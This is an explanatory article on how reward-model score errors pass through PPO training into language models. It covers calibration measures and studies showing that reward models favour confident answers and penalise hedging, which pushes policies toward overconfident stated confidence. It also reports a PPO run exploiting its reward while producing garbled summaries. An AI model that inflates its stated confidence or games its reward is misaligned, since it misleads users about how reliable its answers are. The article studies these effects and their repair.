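# How errors in a reward model's scores pass through PPO into a language model, and when they make it overconfident

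## How does PPO train a language model on a reward model's scores?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer with a single number. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The best-known algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

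During PPO, the score is the only information the language model receives about the quality of its answers. If the reward model gives overly high scores to answers that sound certain, PPO will make the language model sound more certain, and nothing in the procedure limits this change to correct answers. The model becomes overconfident, meaning that its confidence exceeds the rate at which its answers are correct. Overconfidence is easiest to measure when the model ends its answers with a number, such as "Confidence: 9" on a scale of ten, because anyone can compare that number with how often the answers are right.

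### What a score means

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual training sequence: developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then run reinforcement learning, here with PPO. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. It reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns the score $R(x,y)$.

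To fit it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_{\text{chosen}} \text{ preferred to } y_{\text{rejected}}) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice people actually made:

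$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Now take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that $R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + c(x)$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the addition cancels:

$$R'(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - R'(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) = R(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x,y_{\text{rejected}})$$

Adding an offset $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to a reward model's scores does not change the loss on pairwise comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives this result. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on comparing scores across prompts, adds that the offset does not change the reward model's accuracy on pairs or its ranking of responses within a prompt either. A loss that fits scores to absolute ratings, however, does penalise the offset. Because pairwise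 comparisons do not determine the offset, scores for different prompts have no common zero. For example, a 4 for an answer to a medical question and a 1 for a poem do not show that the medical answer is better.

A trained reward model still outputs scores at some level for every prompt, and incidental things such as its random starting weights can influence that level. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, and their results give an idea of how much the level can vary. They trained reward models with 2.8 billion parameters from four random seeds. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.669, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across seeds. The mean score was 0.925, with a standard deviation of 2.386. They also shifted each reward model's scores so that the human-written reference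 summaries averaged zero, but this shifts every score by the same constant and doesn't change the differences between prompts.

### One round of training

PPO uses four models. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The reward model scores the responses. The critic, which is usually as large as a language model, uses the prompt and the text so far to predict how much reward is still to come.

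A round begins with a batch of prompts (512 in the experiment by Huang and colleagues). The policy writes a response to each, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. In that experiment, responses that reached the length limit without an end marker received a fixed score of −1, because the reward model had been trained to score only at that marker.

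PPO does not pass the score on as it stands. It first subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model, the KL penalty, which it levies on every token; the score itself arrives on the last one. The reward for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$r_t = -\beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\;R(x,y)$$

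Here $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the time it wrote the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 on the last token and 0 otherwise. The term in brackets, summed over a response, estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

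Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If the policy writes "9" after "Confidence:" with probability 0.6 and the reference model would have done so with probability 0.3, the penalty for that token is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. In a sample response that they print, the score on the last token is 4.50. The penalty for doubling one token's probability is therefore very small by comparison, and the total becomes significant only when the probabilities of many tokens change or those of a few change a lot. When a token is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, the penalty is negative and acts as a small bonus.

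The next step is to decide which tokens deserve credit. The return $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from token $t$ to the end, and the advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction $V$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k, \qquad A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t})$$

A positive advantage means that the outcome was better than the critic predicted. Lambert illustrates this with a response that scores 0.73, for which the critic predicts 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73 at six successive positions. Without the KL penalties, the return is 0.73 at every position, so the advantages are 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. The early tokens get most of the credit, and the last gets none because the critic had already predicted the score correctly by then.

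Most implementations smooth this estimate with a technique called generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the one-step surprises $\delta_t = r_t + V(x,y_{<t+1}) - V(x,y_{<t})$, with the prediction after the final token set to zero, and adds them up with shrinking weights:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

When $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the return minus the critic's prediction. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that a smaller $\lambda$ makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the critic being right. Huang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$, which would lower the first advantage in the example from 0.28 to about 0.26.

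The critic's prediction is a baseline, an expected reward that the algorithm subtracts to get the advantage. Simpler methods use the average score of the batch or a moving average of past scores as the baseline. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled token makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction.

Reward normalisation subtracts a mean from the scores, divides them by a standard deviation, or does both, which is called whitening. The mean and standard deviation usually come from the current batch. Huang and colleagues whiten the advantages and optionally rescale the rewards without changing their mean.

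With an advantage for every token, PPO can update the policy. It adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the clipped objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the tokens in the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled, so it starts at 1. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer endpoint.

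With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.30 and its advantage is positive, the objective increases with the token's probability up to 0.36 and is flat above that. If its advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.24 and is flat below that. Where the objective is flat, its gradient is zero, so the token stops contributing to the update. If the probability has moved the wrong way, such as down for a token with a positive advantage, the minimum is the unclipped term, and its gradient still works to reverse the move.

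The critic learns in the same round by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that followed, $(V(x,y_{<t}) - G_t)^2$, averaged over tokens. Huang et al. and Zheng et al. both start the critic from a copy of the reward model.

The policy then writes new responses, and the process repeats. Huang and colleagues trained on a million responses over roughly 1,950 rounds, with four passes over each batch. Clipping restrains the policy only within a round, because each new round resets $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Pushes in the same direction can therefore add up over many rounds, and the KL penalty restrains the total change.

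The KL penalty does not always keep the policy close enough to the starting model. In one experiment, two PPO runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy drifted to a KL divergence of around 50 and 85. Both earned more reward than the other runs even after the KL penalty was subtracted, so they did better on the objective that PPO maximizes. But GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time, and inspection showed that the policy had started running whole sentences together without spaces.

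### Where PPO is still in use

PPO's critic takes a lot of compute to train and memory to store, and much recent work does without it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each one's reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation and uses the result as the advantage for every token in the response. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of post-training methods, reports that PPO with a critic has dominated but that recent work favours critic-free methods. These methods have spread furthest in reasoning tasks, where Lambert finds GRPO particularly popular, and *APPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, lists others from ByteDance and MiniMax. For RLHF with a reward model trained on preferences, *Mathematical methods of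 reinforcement learning* (2026) still names PPO as the principal algorithm. Some researchers have also argued for keeping the critic, as in VAPO, a 2025 method cited in *CATPO* (2026). VRPO, cited in *MM-Doc-R1* (2026), returned to value modelling in the same year to cope with noisy rewards. These accounts are researchers' impressions of the literature, not counts of training runs. The developers of the most complex models do not publish full recipes, as Lambert notes, so PPO's share of commercial training is unknown.

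### Two kinds of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to two quantities in a language model. The first is the probability the model assigns to its tokens. Every answer has one, and for a longer answer it is the product of the token probabilities, often adjusted for length. The second is stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, which the model writes in its response.

A model might put probability 0.55 on "Canberra" as the capital of Australia and then write "Confidence: 9". PPO makes the 9 more or less likely according to its advantage, as it does with any other token, and nothing ties the 9 to the 0.55. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a further, behavioural signal, which is whether the model hedges or refuses to answer. It warns against treating these signals as interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while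 its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence 0.7, 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The common summary of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

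$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ the total. Here are ten invented answers, five of them correct:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Both gaps reflect overconfidence, but ECE takes absolute values, so a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would have the same ECE. The estimate is also very noisy with only ten answers, since one more correct answer in the top row would lower it to 0.15.

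The AUC (also AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether the model is more confident when it is right, which ECE does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The ten answers form 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, equal confidence in 12, and lower confidence in 4. The AUC is therefore (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.6, a little above the 0.5 expected by chance.

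The two measures can move independently. Lowering every stated number by 0.25 reduces the ECE to 0.05 but leaves the AUC at 0.6. If training pushed every number up to 0.9, the ECE would rise to 0.4 and the AUC would fall to 0.5. If the model instead wrote 0.5 every time, the ECE would be zero, because half the answers are correct, but the AUC would still fall to 0.5 and the number would no longer help a reader tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026), both on training models to state their confidence, report AUC alongside ECE for this reason.

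The two kinds of confidence can also have very different ECEs within one model. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) measured both in models that read images as well as text. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, the open model MiniCPM-V-2.6 had an ECE of 26.48 percentage points for its token probabilities and 37.19 for its stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with an ECE below 20 for its stated confidence and ECEs of 43.66 and 49.43 for its token probabilities on two other tests. Neither kind of confidence is better calibrated in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies with opposite findings and shows that the method of measurement can change which kind scores better, even when the answers are the same.

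### Rewarding honest numbers

If the aim is for a model to state its confidence truthfully, the reward has to be highest, on average, when it does. A reward with this property is a proper scoring rule. The standard example comes from the Brier score, the average of $(c-z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better, so the reward is $-(c-z)^2$. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

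$$-\big[p\,(1-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2\big] = -(c-p)^2 - p\,(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on $c$, and the first is greatest when $c = p$. Overstating and understating both cost something.

Plausible alternatives fail this test. For example, the reward $1 - |c - z|$ is also higher the closer $c$ is to the outcome $z$. But its expected value is $(1-p) + c\,(2p-1)$, which rises with $c$ whenever $p$ is above one half, so a model that is right 60% of the time would do best by claiming to be certain.

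For the ten answers above, the Brier score is 0.305. Writing 0.5 for every answer would lower it to 0.25. Writing the fraction correct in each group, 0.6 for the first five answers and 0.4 for the rest, would lower it to 0.24. So the Brier score partly rewards distinguishing answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely, which ECE does not.

A reward model's score has no such guarantee, because the Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to give higher scores to the responses people preferred, and those people may not have known whether the answers were correct. Whether a response gains or loses points by ending in 9 instead of 6 depends on the raters' tastes and on what the model learned from them.

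## Which errors do reward models' scores carry, and do they favour confident answers?

Reward models base their scores partly on features that have little to do with the quality of an answer. The part of the score that comes from such a feature is a score bias, and length is the best-known source. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) paired correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems and counted how often each of five reward models scored the correct one higher. Rewriting the correct solutions at nearly three times the length raised an older model's accuracy from 49.5% to 83.7%. It lowered the accuracy of a newer model, which had been trained not to favour length, from 81.2% to 56.2%, so that model's bias had reversed. The five models also favoured agreement with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, they preferred it on 24% to 63% of the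 questions that they otherwise got right. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models' preference for structured responses was off by about 15%, the smallest mismatch among the biases in the study. *BiasReducer* (2026) also names assertiveness among seven superficial qualities in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies to reward models and other automated judges.

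### Words of doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence on how reward models score confidence. It tested a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, by the open-source project OpenAssistant. Each prompt was a question of the form "What is the capital of X?", and each response was only the opening phrase of an answer. Across 183 such pairs, plain openings such as "The answer is" had a mean score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for emphatic ones like "I'm certain it's" and −1.86 for hedged ones like "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

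Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that people prefer the plain one, and the 3.21-point gap between plain and emphatic openings corresponds to a 96% chance. So this reward model penalised emphasis as well, though less than doubt. None of the responses named a capital, so the scores reflect phrasing alone, in fragments quite unlike the full answers that reward models normally score.

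Zhou and colleagues then searched four preference datasets behind this reward model for the same kinds of phrase, and found a preference against hedging but none for emphasis. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected responses and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of the rejected responses and 2.72% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

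### Confidence as a number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence as a number. They used RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. They added an instruction to each prompt to finish with a confidence from 0 to 10 in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the response, then appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the existing responses. They drew the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. A random number carries no information about the response, so any effect it has on the score is bias.

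They ran four set-ups:

| Set-up | What the reward model compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chosen and rejected responses, with no confidence line | The chosen response usually scored higher |
| Reversed | Chosen response with low confidence, rejected response with high confidence | The rejected response won much more often than in the original test |
| Chosen response twice | The same chosen response with high and with low confidence | High confidence consistently scored higher |
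| Rejected response twice | The same rejected response with high and with low confidence | High confidence consistently scored higher |

The last two set-ups best isolate the effect of the confidence number, because the responses differ only in that number. The bias does most harm with the rejected response, because a low number would usually be more accurate there.

The main test covered ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained on comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses no separate reward model, but the trained model's token probabilities contain an implicit reward. Both models showed the bias, as did every other reward model that Leng and colleagues tried, though its strength varied.

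The added instruction could itself have caused the effect, so the test was repeated with only the numbers appended. The bias remained but was weaker, as expected if the instruction helps to give the number its meaning. Without the instruction, "Confidence: 2" is an odd way to end an answer about how to clean a car. The test with the instruction is more relevant to a policy that learns to state its confidence on request, because the training prompts contain that instruction too.

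### Can a correct answer with a hedge beat a wrong one without?

The numbers that Leng and colleagues appended had nothing to do with correctness, and the openings that Zhou and colleagues scored contained no answer at all. Fein and colleagues instead started from what a reward model ought to do when it can tell right from wrong on a task. Write $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $+U$ for an added expression of uncertainty. The scores $r$ should then satisfy

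$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C+U) \;\ge\; r(I+U) \;\ge\; r(I)$$

A correct answer without a hedge should score highest. A hedged correct answer may score somewhat lower, but it must not score below an incorrect one. Among incorrect answers, the hedged version should score higher because readers can at least see that it might be wrong.

The test compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", followed by the same answer. The questions came from four datasets: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of school maths problems; PlausibleQA, which has wrong answers that look likely; and tasks from BigBench, a broad collection. Three of the five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The other two were a recent model from the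 Allen Institute for AI and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer has a hedge (percentage points) | How often a hedged wrong answer outscored the same answer without the hedge (range over four datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27–39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2–10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3–24% |
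| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6–63% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1–10% |

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which a reward model scores the correct answer above an incorrect, unhedged one. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the maths questions, the leaderboard's top model scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time.

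The rates in the last column should be high, but most are very low. The exception is the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer won 62.6% of the time. On the other three datasets, that model's rates were between 6% and 28%, much like those of the other models.

### Do the studies agree?

All three studies found that answers expressing low confidence score lower than more confident ones. The reward model may be lowering scores for doubt or raising them for certainty, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison with an answer that expresses neither.

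Zhou and colleagues made that comparison and found a penalty for doubt but no bonus for emphasis. Fein and colleagues also found a penalty for doubt, but they compared hedged answers with plain ones and did not test emphatic phrases. Leng and colleagues compared responses stating high confidence numbers with responses stating low ones. They did not compare either kind with the same response without a number, so their result doesn't show whether high numbers raise the score or low numbers reduce it. The confidence test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, has the same limitation. It pairs incorrect answers in emphatic wording with correct answers in hedged wording, so a judge could fail either by favouring emphasis or by penalising hedging.

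In prose, a penalty on doubt would favour dropping hedges and writing plain statements, while a bonus for certainty would also favour adding words like "definitely". When every answer must include a confidence score from 0 to 10, the policy can't leave its confidence unstated, and both errors favour a higher score.

A reward model may also treat a numerical confidence score differently from a verbal hedge. "Confidence: 9" looks much like a grade, especially after an instruction that mentions helpfulness, so some of the bias that Leng and colleagues measured could be a preference for high grades. Fein and colleagues report that some reward models favour particular points on a numerical scale, so they used the words "low", "medium" and "high" in their own test of stated confidence. The verbal and numerical results support each other, but neither can replace the other.

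The direction of the bias is clearer than its size. Two of the studies tested the same OpenAssistant model. In the earlier one, a hedge lowered the model's scores for bare openings by nearly 6 points. If it lowered the scores of full answers by as much, a hedged answer would almost never outscore the same answer without the hedge. In the later study, it did so in 27% to 39% of cases where the answer was wrong. The earlier figures therefore probably overstate the bias for full answers, at least in this model. The Skywork models, which are newer and much better at ranking responses, scored the plain version higher far more consistently. A consistent preference can still be small in points, but this one was often large enough to outweigh the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

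The bias towards confident answers can be hard to see in ordinary text. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) measured how a reward model's margin between two responses varied with their surface features, and found a rank correlation of 0.34 for length but only 0.07 for the number of hedge words. This doesn't contradict the controlled tests, because counting hedge words is a poor way to measure how a reward model treats "I'm not entirely sure". The medical responses in one of the study's training sets contain almost six hedge words each, and many of these presumably qualify a detail without casting doubt on the main answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that reward models favour vague statements more than people do, but a vague answer can still sound confident.

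### Where the bias comes from

Human taste could explain why reward models favour confident answers, though this explanation has gaps. Reward models imitate the choices in their training data, and in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, people rejected hedged texts more often than plain ones.

The first concerns size. A 9% difference between hedged and plain texts is small. Even if it means that plain texts won 59 of every 100 comparisons, a gap of only 0.36 points would account for that under the Bradley-Terry model. The same study measured a gap of 5.89 points on bare openings. Either bare openings exaggerate the effect, or the reward model learned a much stronger penalty for hedging than the average in its data.

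The raters also did not compare two versions of one answer, so hedged texts may have lost because they were worse in other ways. In a separate part of the study, Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer MMLU questions, and the answers with hedges were correct 32% of the time, against 53% for those with emphatic phrases. A hedge is therefore some evidence of a wrong answer, for a reward model as well as for a rater who cannot check the facts. The comparisons alone may not show whether the raters penalised doubt itself or bad answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, so a superficial feature can look the same as one that matters. If doubtful answers are usually worse, a penalty on doubt and a penalty on bad answers fit nearly the same choices.

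Reward models' preference for high confidence scores is even harder to trace to raters. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain neither prompts that ask for a confidence score nor responses that give one. Raters therefore had little chance to choose "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2", so the reward models must have carried the preference over from something else. Possible sources include a dislike of verbal doubt and an association of high numbers with good ratings, but the studies do not distinguish between them.

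Training data can also push a reward model towards favouring hedged responses. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* includes a control model trained on pairs in which the chosen response was longer and more hedged. In that model, the correlation between hedge words and the score margin rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Length changed along with hedging, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hedging, but it suggests that how a reward model scores hedged responses depends on its training examples.

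Rating instructions could supply better examples. A rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the lowest of five marks to a confident answer that is entirely wrong, and the second lowest to a wrong but unconfident one. An answer that expresses no uncertainty counts as confident. Raters have to know whether an answer is correct to apply the rubric.

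### Is a penalty on hedging a mistake?

Raters' preference for confident answers is arguably reasonable. Adding "I'm not sure, but" to a correct answer makes it less useful, because the reader then has to check it.

User experiments by Zhou and colleagues support this. Participants saw trivia questions about obscure capitals with the opening of an AI system's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the emphatic openings and about the same share of the plain ones, but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. In one group, five correct answers in the first 20 rounds were hedged, and participants averaged 66% in those rounds. In another, five incorrect answers were phrased emphatically instead, and participants averaged 76%. Needless hedging therefore lowered scores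 more at first, but the effect faded. Over the remaining rounds, in which the wording matched the correctness of the answers, the group that had seen needless hedges averaged 98%, while the group that had seen emphatic incorrect answers averaged 86%.

The ordering that Fein and colleagues use already grants the reply, since it puts a plain correct answer above a hedged one. It does not allow the same penalty on a wrong answer. The scoring of the game shows why. Relying on a correct answer earned a participant one point, relying on an incorrect one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Suppose that readers rely on plain answers and look up hedged ones, and that an answer is correct with probability $p$. On average the plain version earns

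$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

and the hedged version earns nothing. The plain version is better when $p$ is above one half, and the hedged version is better below it. If a mistake costs $k$ points instead of one, the threshold rises to $k/(1+k)$, which is 0.75 for $k = 3$. A medical question would call for a high $k$ and a pub quiz for a low one.

Rewarding every hedge would be wrong too, because it would favour doubt about answers that are almost certainly right. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, penalises hedging because a model can exploit the judge by hedging systematically. It allows some hedges without penalty, with more allowed in longer captions, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond the allowance.

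A sensible penalty for hedging would therefore depend on how likely the answer is to be right, but in the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the penalty hardly varied with this. For example, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on the MMLU questions it ranked correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those it ranked wrongly.

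### Removing the direction for doubt

Fein and colleagues repaired the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and the final layer converts that list into a score. The repair assumes that hedging shifts the hidden state in roughly one direction. To find it, the researchers took answers with and without the hedge, averaged the hidden states of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to length one, which gives the direction $\mathbf{p}$. For any new response with hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, they then removed the part that lies along $\mathbf{p}$:

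$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component, and the final layer scores what is left. Finding the direction used 500 examples per dataset, except for BigBench, where it used 1,172.

The repair almost eliminated the average fall in accuracy from hedging the correct answer, which had been 22.6 points. The fall was now between −1.5 and 1.8 points for the four recent models, while hedging the correct answer raised the OpenAssistant model's accuracy by 3.6 points. The remaining preference for plain answers also began to depend on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. For Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU, the plain version of the correct answer scored higher than the hedged one 65.4% of the time when the model ranked the question correctly and 33.7% when it did not. This dependence was less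 clear on the maths questions, where Skywork-Qwen-8B still scored the plain version higher 60.8% of the time when it ranked the answers wrongly.

The drop from 99.7% to 65.4% is a drawback, because the plain version of a correct answer should get the higher score. Overall ranking did not get worse, as mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the repair. On 257 RewardBench 2 pairs where the original and repaired models disagreed, GPT-5.1 rated the responses for how uncertain they sounded on a ten-point scale. Those favoured by the repaired models averaged 3.29, and those favoured by the original models averaged 2.40. The difference is modest, but it shows that the direction captures more than the one phrase used to find it.

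Even with equal accuracy, the repaired scores could lead PPO to a different policy. In one of the Skywork models, the repair reduced the mean gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses from 20.22 points to 5.23. Lamparth and colleagues explain that multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing the KL weight $\beta$ by $c$. Smaller gaps would therefore leave the policy closer to the reference model unless the developer lowered $\beta$ to match.

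The repair worked less reliably on stated confidence. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and noted which version the reward model scored highest. They correlated that choice with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. Before any repair, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.35. A reward model that chose at random would also produce a correlation near zero, so such a value does not by itself show a bias towards "high".

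Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13 and for the AllenAI model from 0.27 to 0.10. Removing them at half strength instead raised the AllenAI model's correlation to 0.33 and left Skywork-Llama-8B's unchanged. At one and a half times full strength, the correlations for all five models were close to zero. Fein and colleagues suggest that in the models that started with better correlations, the directions for stated confidence also carry information about correctness, some of which is lost when they are removed. They did not train a policy on the repaired scores.

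## How does an error in the score change the policy?

An error in the score changes what the policy learns only if it differs between responses to the same prompt. Splitting the score into three parts makes this visible:

$$R(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x) + b(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response, $c$ is the prompt-level offset (the same for every response to the prompt), and $b$ is a bonus for some trait of the response, such as sounding certain. A penalty on hedging is a negative bonus. In the algebra below, $b$ also includes reward model errors that follow no obvious trait.

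### Where training would end up

PPO tries to raise the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, the ideal policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

To find it, multiply each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$, then divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one:

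$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The objective equals $-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

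The offset drops out of this formula. It multiplies every response's weight by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$ and multiplies $Z(x)$ by the same factor. The bonus does not drop out. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ that differ by $\Delta q$ in quality and $\Delta b$ in bonus, the odds of the first against the second are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\;\exp\Big(\frac{\Delta q + \Delta b}{\beta}\Big)$$

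If the two are equally good, the bonus alone multiplies the odds by $\exp(\Delta b/\beta)$.

Suppose an answer can end in "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 3". The reference model writes each half the time, and both endings are equally good, but the reward model scores the 9 higher by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of the 9 grow by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, and it appears 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the 9 appears more than 99.99% of the time. Leng and colleagues used these two values of $\beta$ as the initial KL coefficients for their Mistral and Llama runs.

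Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the 9 in only 52.5% of comparisons. But the optimum raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$, which is the 20th power when $\beta = 0.05$ and the 100th when $\beta = 0.01$. So a reward model can give two endings almost the same score and still lead PPO towards a policy that nearly always writes one of them.

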